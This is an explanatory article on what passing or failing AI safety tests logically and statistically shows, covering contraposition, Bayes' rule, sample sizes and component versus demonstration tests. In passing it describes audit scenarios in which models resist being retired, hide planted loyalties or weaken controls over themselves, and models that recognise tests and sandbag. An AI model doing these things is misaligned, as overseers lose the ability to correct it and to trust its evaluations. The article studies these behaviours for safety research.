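# Necessary and Sufficient Conditions in AI Safety Evaluation: What Passing or Failing a Test Shows

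## Safety tests and the two kinds of condition

AI safety evaluation is the testing of AI models for their potential to cause serious harm. Companies test the models they build, and government institutes and independent groups also run tests. Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. If testers find a worrying ability, they still have to ask whether the model is dangerous, and if they find no trouble, they still have to ask whether it is safe. Logicians analyze such questions using the concepts of necessary and sufficient conditions.

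### The tests and the threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Testers can seldom try out the harm itself. To learn for certain whether a chatbot can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, they would have to let novices make and release one, an obstacle that the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) discusses. They therefore use proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper than the real one, such as biology exam questions or laboratory work on a pathogen that does not spread between people. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes proxies in its definition of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which it describes as measuring performance on tasks that should give strong evidence about the ability of real concern.

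In red-teaming, testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures that keep an ability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. The testers may already know that the model could explain how to make a nerve agent, and want to find out whether a determined user can get it to do so. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), human experts and attack algorithms consistently extract harmful behaviour from the most capable systems, though red teams also miss weaknesses.

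An alignment audit is a systematic search for hidden aims, deception or other unwanted tendencies in a model. It examines what the model is inclined to do, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation examines what it is able to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) drew this distinction between propensity and capability early on. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for auditors to practise on. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that it does not admit to when asked directly. Audits of models meant for real use also look for less unusual behaviour. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an automated auditor put models through 16 scenarios. In one, the model learns partway through a task that its operators will retire it, and another model grades how far it goes in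 resisting.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law calls for stronger protection. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR compared the published safety policies of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A town that shuts its floodgates when the river gauge reads four metres uses the same kind of threshold, but a gauge is easy to read. Capability thresholds may be fairly abstract, in which case testers struggle to tell whether a model has definitely reached one.

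### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition A is *sufficient* for B if the truth of A guarantees the truth of B, and *necessary* for B if B cannot hold without A. Being a square is sufficient for having four sides, while having four sides is necessary but not sufficient for being a square, since many four-sided figures are not squares. Swartz (1997) gives these examples in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* and adds that any two conditions stand in exactly one of four relations: A is necessary but not sufficient for B, sufficient but not necessary, both, or neither.

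It is often easy to list some necessary conditions but hard to list them all. Swartz quotes a textbook whose author gave five conditions for hearing music from a Walkman (a working player, good batteries, earphones plugged in and so on) and declared them jointly sufficient. Swartz's students easily found more, such as that the listener must not be deaf and the tape must not be at its end. Anyone who draws up a list of tests that a safe model ought to pass risks the same mistake of treating an incomplete list as sufficient.

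Now take a smoke alarm as the test and a fire as the danger. The alarm's sounding is a positive result, meaning that the test has shown what it looks for. Silence is a negative result, or a pass. The owner of the alarm may hope for two things:

- **No false alarms.** Whenever the alarm sounds, there is a fire.
- **No misses.** Whenever there is a fire, the alarm sounds.

Burnt toast refutes the claim of no false alarms. A flat battery on the night of a fire refutes the claim of no misses.

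People who argue about AI tests use at least four phrasings: a positive result is *sufficient* for danger, a positive result is *necessary* for danger, a pass is *necessary* for safety, or a pass is *sufficient* for safety. These four phrasings express only two distinct claims, the same two that the owner of the smoke alarm has in mind. The proof uses contraposition, the rule that "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A". The two sentences are equivalent because each is false only when A is true and B is false. By the same rule, "A is necessary for B" can be written as "if B, then A".

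Write P for a positive result and D for danger. A pass is then not-P, and safety is not-D.

Suppose that a positive result (P) is sufficient for danger (D), so that if P, then D. By contraposition, if not D, then not P, which means that a safe model passes the test. Passing is therefore necessary for safety.

Suppose instead that a positive result is necessary for danger, so if D, then P. By contraposition, if not P, then not D. A model that passes is therefore safe, so a pass is sufficient for safety.

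| Claim | Put in terms of a positive result | Put in terms of a pass | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarms (if P, then D) | Sufficient for danger | Necessary for safety | A safe model with a positive result |
| No misses (if D, then P) | Necessary for danger | Sufficient for safety | A dangerous model that passes |

Some philosophers go further and treat the equivalence as a definition. G. H. von Wright proposed that A is a sufficient condition of B if and only if the absence of A is a necessary condition of the absence of B (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, 2003). Substituting "positive result" for A and "danger" for B gives the top row of the table.

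Neither claim implies the other. A fire alarm with an excellent sensor and an unreliable battery may sound only when there is a fire, yet miss half of all fires. An alarm wired to sound constantly never misses a fire, but nearly all of its alarms are false. The two claims also need different evidence. Evaluators check for false alarms by testing models known to be harmless and seeing whether any gives a positive result. They check for misses by testing models known to be dangerous, which are harder to find, and seeing whether any passes.

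The derivation assumes that every test ends in either a positive result or a pass. Real tests sometimes end in neither, because the testers run out of time or the score is inconclusive. Not passing then differs from giving a positive result, so the four phrasings are no longer all equivalent.

Shevlane and colleagues also call model evaluation "necessary but *not sufficient*" for identifying and mitigating extreme risks. This sounds like one of the four claims, but it is about *doing* the tests. Developers need to run them to find the risks, and they may still overlook some. It does not follow that *passing* the tests is necessary for safety. That would require showing that no safe model ever gives a positive result, which Shevlane and colleagues do not argue.

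### The converse error

The converse of "if A, then B" is "if B, then A". Mistaking a conditional for its converse is called the converse error, or affirming the consequent. People make this mistake easily because "if" often implies "only if" in ordinary talk. A child who hears "if you tidy your room, you can watch television" will assume that an untidy room means no television.

Anyone who wants to produce a virus in a laboratory needs a workable protocol, so a model that could take a novice all the way to a live virus must be able to help the novice write one. Such a model will therefore do well on a protocol test. The error is to infer the converse, that a model that does well on a protocol test could take a novice all the way to a live virus. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites two experiments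 that bear on this inference. In one, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the laboratory work itself, and access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed its stages.

This result shows that going from a good protocol to a live virus is an inference that needs a separate argument about materials, manual technique and the patience to repeat failed steps. It doesn't show that current models are harmless, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect and models have improved a good deal since the middle of 2025. CSIS says more generally that an impressive skill "is not automatically a dangerous capability" and becomes one only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm.

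People also make this error in the opposite direction. Red-teamers who break a safeguard have shown that it is weak, but failing to break a safeguard does not show that it is strong. That conclusion assumes that red-teaming has no misses, meaning that red-teamers break every weak safeguard. A successful attack is no evidence for this assumption, even if red-teaming has no false alarms, meaning that every safeguard red-teamers break is weak.

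### Fact, evidence and rule

So far, "if P, then D" has stood for a strict claim about the world, which a single counterexample refutes. Hardly any test meets that standard in either direction. In Swartz's fourfold scheme, for example, the sounding of a real smoke alarm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fire, yet it would be foolish to ignore the alarm. People usually mean something weaker by such a conditional, or something of a different kind.

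A test result may provide only a degree of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of relation with the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar". If Lambert's lively talk makes seminars good, his presence is a reason *why* the seminar was good. If he says little but has a knack for choosing good seminars, his presence is only a reason for *thinking* that it was good. Test results are generally reasons of the second kind. A model's exam score can be a reason for thinking that the model is dangerous, but the score does not make it dangerous.

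Evidence comes in degrees, and the equivalences in the table can fail for claims that are only probable, because contraposition preserves certainty but not high probability. Suppose that 90 of 100 models are dangerous and that a crude test gives a positive result for all 100. "If the result is positive, the model is very probably dangerous" is then true, because 90% of the positive results are correct. Its contrapositive, "if the model is safe, it will very probably pass", is false, because none of the ten safe models passes. For the same reason, a model that passes a test can still be more likely dangerous than safe even if the test catches most dangerous models, because how far a pass lowers the probability of danger also depends on how probable danger was beforehand.

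A conditional may also express a rule. "If the alarm sounds, leave the building" is neither true nor false, so a false alarm doesn't refute it. We judge such a rule by what happens when people follow it. The Carnegie Endowment's paper gives the general form for AI, which is that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place. Company safety frameworks contain many rules of this type, such as "if the threshold is crossed, we will add safeguards."

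A rule can be reasonable even when the matching factual claim is false. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss L if the model is dangerous. Adding it is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is greater than C/L. If the loss would be 200 times the cost, the safeguard is worth adding at any probability above 0.5%. If a positive test result puts the probability of danger at 2%, the rule "if the result is positive, add the safeguard" is good policy, even though the claim "if the result is positive, the model is dangerous" is wrong 49 times out of 50. This calculation assumes that the safeguard works and that someone can estimate L, which is difficult for catastrophic risks. But the asymmetry between a modest, certain cost and a very large, unlikely loss does not depend on the exact figures.

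Another reason is that developers need months to build some protections and cannot test a model every day while they train it. A rule can therefore include a buffer, so that it applies when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before anyone has shown that the model has it. Shevlane and colleagues recommend a different kind of cautious rule, under which developers should *treat* a model as highly dangerous when its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm if someone misused it or if its aims were bad. Developers can apply this rule without knowing whether either is the case.

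Developers have acted on rules like these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) recounts that in 2025 several companies announced either that new models had triggered early-warning alerts or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a crossed threshold. The companies applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Their announcements show that they followed a rule about when to add safeguards, not that the models were dangerous. We also can't infer that a model is safe because its developer made no such announcement, since the developer may have found no occasion to apply its rule or may not have applied it.

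Rules also have drawbacks. People take down a smoke alarm that goes off whenever they make toast, and a threshold set too low requires expensive protections for models that don't pose the risk. Logic alone can't determine whether a rule is wise, because that depends on the specific risk and protection.

### "Pass" and "safe"

In ordinary English, a model that answers a virology exam as well as an expert has passed the exam. If the exam is a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same score means the model has failed the safety check. Specialists use "pass" in both senses, sometimes in a single paper. Shevlane and colleagues write of dangerous-capability thresholds that models have "passed", which is bad, and of a model that behaves well for the sake of "passing the evaluation process", which would be good if the behaviour were sincere. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*,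 a "pass condition" is a result that puts the model comfortably below the threshold, so a model passes by scoring low.

From here on, "pass" means only a negative result, in which the testers found nothing of concern. A "positive result" means, as in medicine, that the test found what it was looking for. A model that does well on a test of dangerous skill gets a "high score", not a "pass".

The word "safe" covers more than any test does. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* says that the usual answer to what it means for AI to be safe is the somewhat vague "it depends". It depends partly on the harm in question. A model that is no help with biological viruses may be very good at breaking into computers.

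Whether a model is safe also depends on how it is used. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can undo that training, so the same model may be safe behind a company's filters and unsafe as a free download. Safety also depends on who the users are, because a model that adds nothing to what a state laboratory already knows may add a great deal for a novice. The audit of the Beam model has a similar restriction. It measured how often a model took an opportunity to weaken a control over itself in constructed scenarios. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this does not establish that the model could weaken live controls, or that it would do so in deployment.

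Safety is a matter of degree. A developer may offer a safety case for a system, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument that the system is "acceptably safe in a given operational context". Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before such an argument can succeed or fail.

The equivalences in the table depend on this precision. In the derivation, "safe" meant only not-D. If D is the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen, then even a test that never misses can guarantee only that the model lacks that ability. Concluding that the model is "safe to release" changes the meaning of "safe", and contraposition does not justify that step. A test could support a narrower claim, such as that this model, with its filters running and its weights secured, raises by no more than a stated amount the chance that a person with undergraduate training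 in biology succeeds in making a known pathogen.

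## How much a clean test result lowers the probability of danger

Passing a test can make it less probable that a model is dangerous, though it seldom proves that the model is safe. Testers can calculate how much the probability falls from three numbers. The *prior* is the probability of danger before the test. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the test gives a positive result when the danger is present, and the *false-positive rate* is the probability that it does so when the danger is absent. A smoke alarm that sounds for every fire has a sensitivity of 100%, and one that sounds only for fires has a false-positive rate of zero.

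### Bayes' rule

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, and the test for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Imagine 1,000 such models. Of the 200 that have the ability, 160 test positive and 40 pass. Of the 800 that lack it, 80 test positive and 720 pass. So 760 models pass, and 40 of these are dangerous, or about 5%. Of the 240 that test positive, 160 are dangerous, or about 67%.

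Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. If the prior is *d*, the sensitivity *s* and the false-positive rate *f*, the probability of danger after a pass is

d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

With a sensitivity of only 50%, 100 dangerous models pass alongside the 720 safe ones, so a model that passes still has a 12% chance of being dangerous. With a sensitivity of 10%, the same as the false-positive rate, a pass provides no information, and the chance of danger stays at 20%. With a higher prior of 60%, a pass on the original test still leaves a 25% chance of danger.

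The rule is simpler in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds of danger by the likelihood ratio (1 − s)/(1 − f), where s is the test's sensitivity and f is its false alarm rate. Since 1 − f is at most 1, this ratio is at least 1 − s. A pass on a test with 80% sensitivity therefore cuts the odds to a fifth at best, even if the test never gives a false alarm.

Developers seldom report the sensitivity of their tests. To measure it, they need to run the test on a positive control, a model they already know has the ability, and count how often the test detects that ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none publish the resulting rate. Exercises in which auditors look for planted flaws measure the sensitivity of alignment audits. Even a published rate might be too high for the model being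 tested, for instance if that model recognises the test and underperforms on purpose.

Sensitivity can also depend on how capable the model is. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) includes a simulation in which the detection rate drops to 10% beyond a certain level of danger, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to design harder tests. Past that level, the tests increasingly underestimate what the model can do. Sensitivity measured on last year's models may not hold for a much more capable one.

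The false-positive rate is easier to forget, particularly in red-teaming, where testers tend to report how often their attacks succeed. Kaur compares two imaginary attack campaigns that each break 90% of unsafe models. The first also breaks 10% of acceptable models, so if it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The second breaks 85% of acceptable models, so its failure cuts those odds by only a third. Five independent failures of the second campaign are weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the first.

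### Absence of evidence

If a test carries any information about whether a model has an ability, a clean result is evidence that the model lacks it. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," popular in this field, is therefore false for such tests. A clean result is still not proof. *Limitations*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, treats this as a core challenge: evaluations can definitively confirm that a model has an ability but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one.

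The prior probability of danger always equals the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example, the test has a 24% chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability of danger to 67%, and a 76% chance of a pass, which would lower it to 5.3%. The weighted average is 20%, the same as the prior. So if a positive result would raise the probability of danger, a pass must lower it at least slightly.

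A positive result and a pass can change the probability of danger by very different amounts. If a test catches only 5% of dangerous models but never gives a false alarm, a positive result makes danger certain, while a pass lowers a 20% prior only to 19.2%. The slogan is nearly right for tests like this one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* more carefully states that current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, which is compatible with a pass being evidence.

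Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, thinks critics of safety benchmarks have overcorrected, and gives a calculation for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of such prompts. A run with no harmful answers is then about 14 times as probable at the lower rate, which is substantial evidence for that rate. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run is only 1.3 times as probable at the lower one, so a test of the same size gives weaker evidence about rarer harms.

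Kaur adds that when harm is common enough, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is true but less striking than it sounds, because both results can support the same conclusion. In 520 answers, we would expect about five harmful ones at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. A run with exactly one harmful answer therefore favours the lower rate, and a clean run favours it more strongly.

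### Zero successes in n trials

Many tests consist of repeated trials, such as 100 attempts at a hacking task, and testers often report that the model never succeeded. Suppose that its true success rate is p and that the trials are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

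p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Successes that rate would give in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3 million | about one in a million | about 1 |

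The 95% means that if the true rate were 3% or more, a run of 100 trials would come out clean at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3%. That claim requires a prior, although a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives almost the same limit.

The last column of the table is calculated by multiplication. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same method to turn a measured failure rate into an expected number of failures in deployment, and also shows how much that number depends on the definition of failure. In its tests, a Gemma model failed to refuse about 14% of the time, but these cases count as failures only if the definition includes more than harmful answers.

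If the success rate is 1%, a user who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So 300 clean trials offer little reassurance about a user who is willing to try 300 times and can recognise a success.

Running three million trials is practical when each trial is a short text that software can grade, but not when each is an experiment in which people do laboratory work. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each request, just over three million answers per model. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

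Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, which can estimate low rates of harmful answers from fewer samples than counting requires. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. This let them estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. A clean run of 500 ordinary samples would have shown only that the rate was probably below 0.6%. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, so they could not directly check estimates of rates far below one in 10,000.

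### Declaring an ability absent

Developers and regulators may prefer instead to start by choosing a success rate below which they would count an ability as absent. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a hypothesis-testing problem. They argue that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely rigorous evidence that it cannot do it at a rate that matters for policy.

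In one set-up, testers choose a threshold rate p₀, run n independent trials and count k successes. They may conclude that the true rate is below p₀ only if k or fewer successes would be improbable at a true rate of p₀ or above. This puts the burden of proof on whoever says that the ability is absent. If there are too few trials, testers can't conclude that the rate is below p₀ even if the model never succeeds.

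Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests of this kind, together with curves showing their *power*, the chance that a test clears a model whose rate is below the threshold. If the threshold is 1% and testers accept a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model exactly on it, they need 299 trials with no success. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of passing that test. If the testers instead plan for 473 trials and allow one success, the risk stays at 5% and the power rises to 92%.

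Testers can also run fewer trials by checking the evidence as it comes in. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each trial, testers compare how well two candidate success rates explain the results so far, and they stop once the evidence for one is strong enough. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formula for a run without successes. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.1%, with a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model and a 10% risk of wrongly failing to clear one, testers can stop after 320 clean trials. A success along the way adds about 255 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the method cuts the average number of trials by up to 40% when the ability is absent.

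Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide corrections for developers who test many abilities at once. Suppose a model sits exactly on the threshold for ten separate abilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which here gives 0.5% per test. At a threshold of 1%, this raises the number of clean trials needed for each ability from 299 to 528. The Simes correction, which they also derive, is less strict.

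In a reanalysis of published data using these methods, several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The tests were too small to support those claims, though the models may still have lacked the abilities. Whether a test counts as underpowered also depends on how one turns a phrase like "meaningful help" into a number.

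Kaur's audit of eight public test suites found that seven have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5% if the true harm rate is 1%. A harm rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts, but the largest suite has only 2,100. The right standard of evidence also depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs 915 clean trials to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

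### What the formulas assume

These sample sizes all assume independent trials. Asking a model the same question 300 times, at a setting where it always gives the same answer, amounts to one trial. Less extreme versions of this problem are common because benchmarks often contain many prompts written from a few templates. If each group of similar prompts has ten members and the correlation within groups is 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1.9. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean run would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. When an expert attacker adapts each attempt to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

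A published result may not make clear what counted as a trial. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported the results only by prompt. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

The formulas also assume that test tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks of real use. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standardised set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that real-world tasks don't come from standardised sets. Running more trials doesn't fix this. If a model fails only on requests in Welsh and the test is in English, even a million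 clean trials won't reveal the failure.

Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from a public chat service. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of those queries were presumably harmless, so we can't infer from this whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

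An attacker also breaks the assumption, by choosing inputs because they work. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past a model's training. That rate is negligible in random testing, but once someone finds the prompt and posts it online, the success rate among people who want to misuse the model could approach 100%. Testers who face an adversary need to know how hard the successful inputs are to find, which a random sample doesn't measure. Angell and colleagues found that even innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

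### Tests that share a blind spot

A developer who isn't satisfied with one test can run another. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 40 dangerous and 720 safe ones passed the first test. If a second test has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first test's, 8 of the 40 dangerous models and 648 of the 720 safe ones will pass it too. The probability that a model is dangerous is then 1.2% if it passed both tests, down from 5.3% after the first.

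Now suppose that 30 of those 40 dangerous models show their ability only after a kind of fine-tuning that neither test includes. The second test can't catch these 30, though it catches nearly all of the other ten. The probability of danger after both passes is then about 4.5%, so the second test has lowered it only slightly. A third test of the same kind would raise it to 4.9%, because almost all the dangerous models left by then are ones these tests can't detect, while each further test still removes a tenth of the remaining safe models through false alarms.

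Software engineers had hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Butler and Finelli explain the appeal in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict.

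This happens partly because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. The same could happen when separate teams test an AI. An ability that one team finds hard to bring out is probably hard for the other to bring out, even if the teams never communicate.

### The argument from safety engineering

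Around 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He was right that testing cannot prove a program free of bugs when it has too many possible inputs to try them all. How much confidence testing can give is a separate question, and in 1993 two papers set out the limits for systems that must almost never fail.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts with requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil aircraft equipment. It shows that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and we had no prior beliefs about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only 50%. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, we would therefore need to test the program for a billion hours,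 or about 114,000 years. To be as confident after a shorter test, we would need a strong prior belief that the system is reliable, based on something other than the test.

A good record with earlier products is limited evidence that the next one will meet its requirement. Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if n products built by the same method have all met the requirement and we again start with no prior beliefs. After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Changing a product also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Retraining an AI model after testing it creates the same difficulty.

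Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion using classical statistics. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would wait over a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait with one copy falls to 1.3 years.

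Language models partly fit this exception because testers can query many copies of a model at once. But people also use the models on a very large scale. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a billion still means one failure a day on average, and testers would need about three billion clean trials to support the claim that the rate is that low.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged their basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt had shifted to other questions, such as whether the software that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

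Statisticians have since found ways to rely less on strong priors. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then uses whichever complete prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer. Researchers have applied it to self-driving cars, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an extension to staged deployment, in which the operator starts with limited use to keep the early risk small and expands as safe operation accumulates. Staged deployment suits harms that people notice quickly and can recover from, but it is poorly suited to a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because the first failure could be catastrophic.

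Another response is to avoid needing such reliability from software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed more protection, they had to add separate safety mechanisms.

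## When a high score on a dangerous-capability test is reason for concern

A high score on a dangerous-capability test is more worrying when the test covers more of the harmful activity. A trial in which novices try to make a harmless virus covers a good deal of it, whereas a quiz about viruses covers very little.

### Component tests and demonstration tests

A *component test* measures one skill needed to cause the harm, such as working out why an experiment failed. In a *demonstration test*, people or models carry out something close to the whole harmful activity, with a harmless substitute for the dangerous part.

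Suppose a model can't enable a novice to make a known virus unless it has a certain skill. The skill is then necessary for the danger, so a low score on a test of that skill is strong evidence against the danger, provided that the testers tried hard enough to bring the skill out. A high score shows only that the model has the skill. Inferring the danger from a high score would be the converse error, because the novice needs other things as well.

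Demonstration tests work the other way round. If novices make a harmless virus with the model's help, and that virus is about as hard to make as the dangerous one, they could probably have made the dangerous one too. So if the result is positive (P), then D. But a failure doesn't show that D is false, because the participants may have run out of time or used a harder method than an attacker would choose.

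| Design | High score or success | Low score or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | Does not rule the danger in, because the harm takes other skills too | Tends to rule the danger out, because the harm requires this skill |
| Demonstration test | Tends to rule the danger in, because the test leaves out little of the harmful activity | Does not rule the danger out, because other people, other methods or more time might succeed |

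A good component test has few misses, while a good demonstration test has few false alarms. Suppose again that 20% of models are dangerous. If 98% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones score high on a component test, a high score raises the probability of danger only to 29%, but a low score cuts it to about 1%. If a demonstration test succeeds with 40% of the dangerous models and 2% of the harmless ones, a success raises the probability to 83%, but a failure lowers it only to 13%.

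Testers also learn almost nothing from a high score on a component test once nearly every new model gets one, whether or not the model is dangerous. They then call the benchmark *saturated*.

### Righetti's argument and the reply

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), Luca Righetti imagines the head of an AI company putting its model through a series of biology tests. The model scores in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad contestants, but sceptics answer that anyone could have looked up the same facts. So experts write questions that a search engine can't answer, though these still test knowledge. The UK AI Safety Institute had done this, and found that leading models did as well as biology PhD students who spent an hour on each question with internet access.

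The next step is to test whether the model can diagnose a failed experiment. When the startup FutureHouse tried this, models did much worse than PhD researchers, although the researchers could use tools and the models could not. A low score gives a developer some reassurance about releasing the model. But if next year's model does well, the developer still won't know whether it could teach a layperson to make a weapon, because a layperson may not know what to ask or may lack the manual skill to act on the answer.

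Models soon reached that level. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Until then, companies could cite scores below expert level as a reason to think their models were safe, but on most biology benchmarks they no longer can.

Righetti worried that companies would keep making the tests a little harder until models matched experts on all of them, while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify locking down a model's weights or pausing development. He therefore proposed working backwards from a test whose positive result would persuade almost everyone. In his hypothetical gold standard, non-experts try to create a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each gets $50,000, a space resembling a garage laboratory and perhaps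 three months, and has to find the method, buy the equipment and get past suppliers' customer checks alone.

He admits that people would argue about the details, such as whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough or the threshold should be 50%. In the LessWrong comments on the article, someone asks what would follow if both groups often succeeded. The reply is that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on AI models would probably not be the way to reduce the risk, since people could succeed without AI.

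Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil start from the opposite presumption in *Taking control* (2023). They want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries must, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which compares the two positions. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which Wasil co-wrote, gives the example of infant cribs, for which regulators often require evidence of safety instead of waiting for proof that a particular crib is dangerous.

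Both sides can accept the table above. They disagree about a model that does well on component tests but has either not taken a demonstration test or not succeeded at one. The company may release such a model if critics must prove it dangerous, but not if the company must prove it safe.

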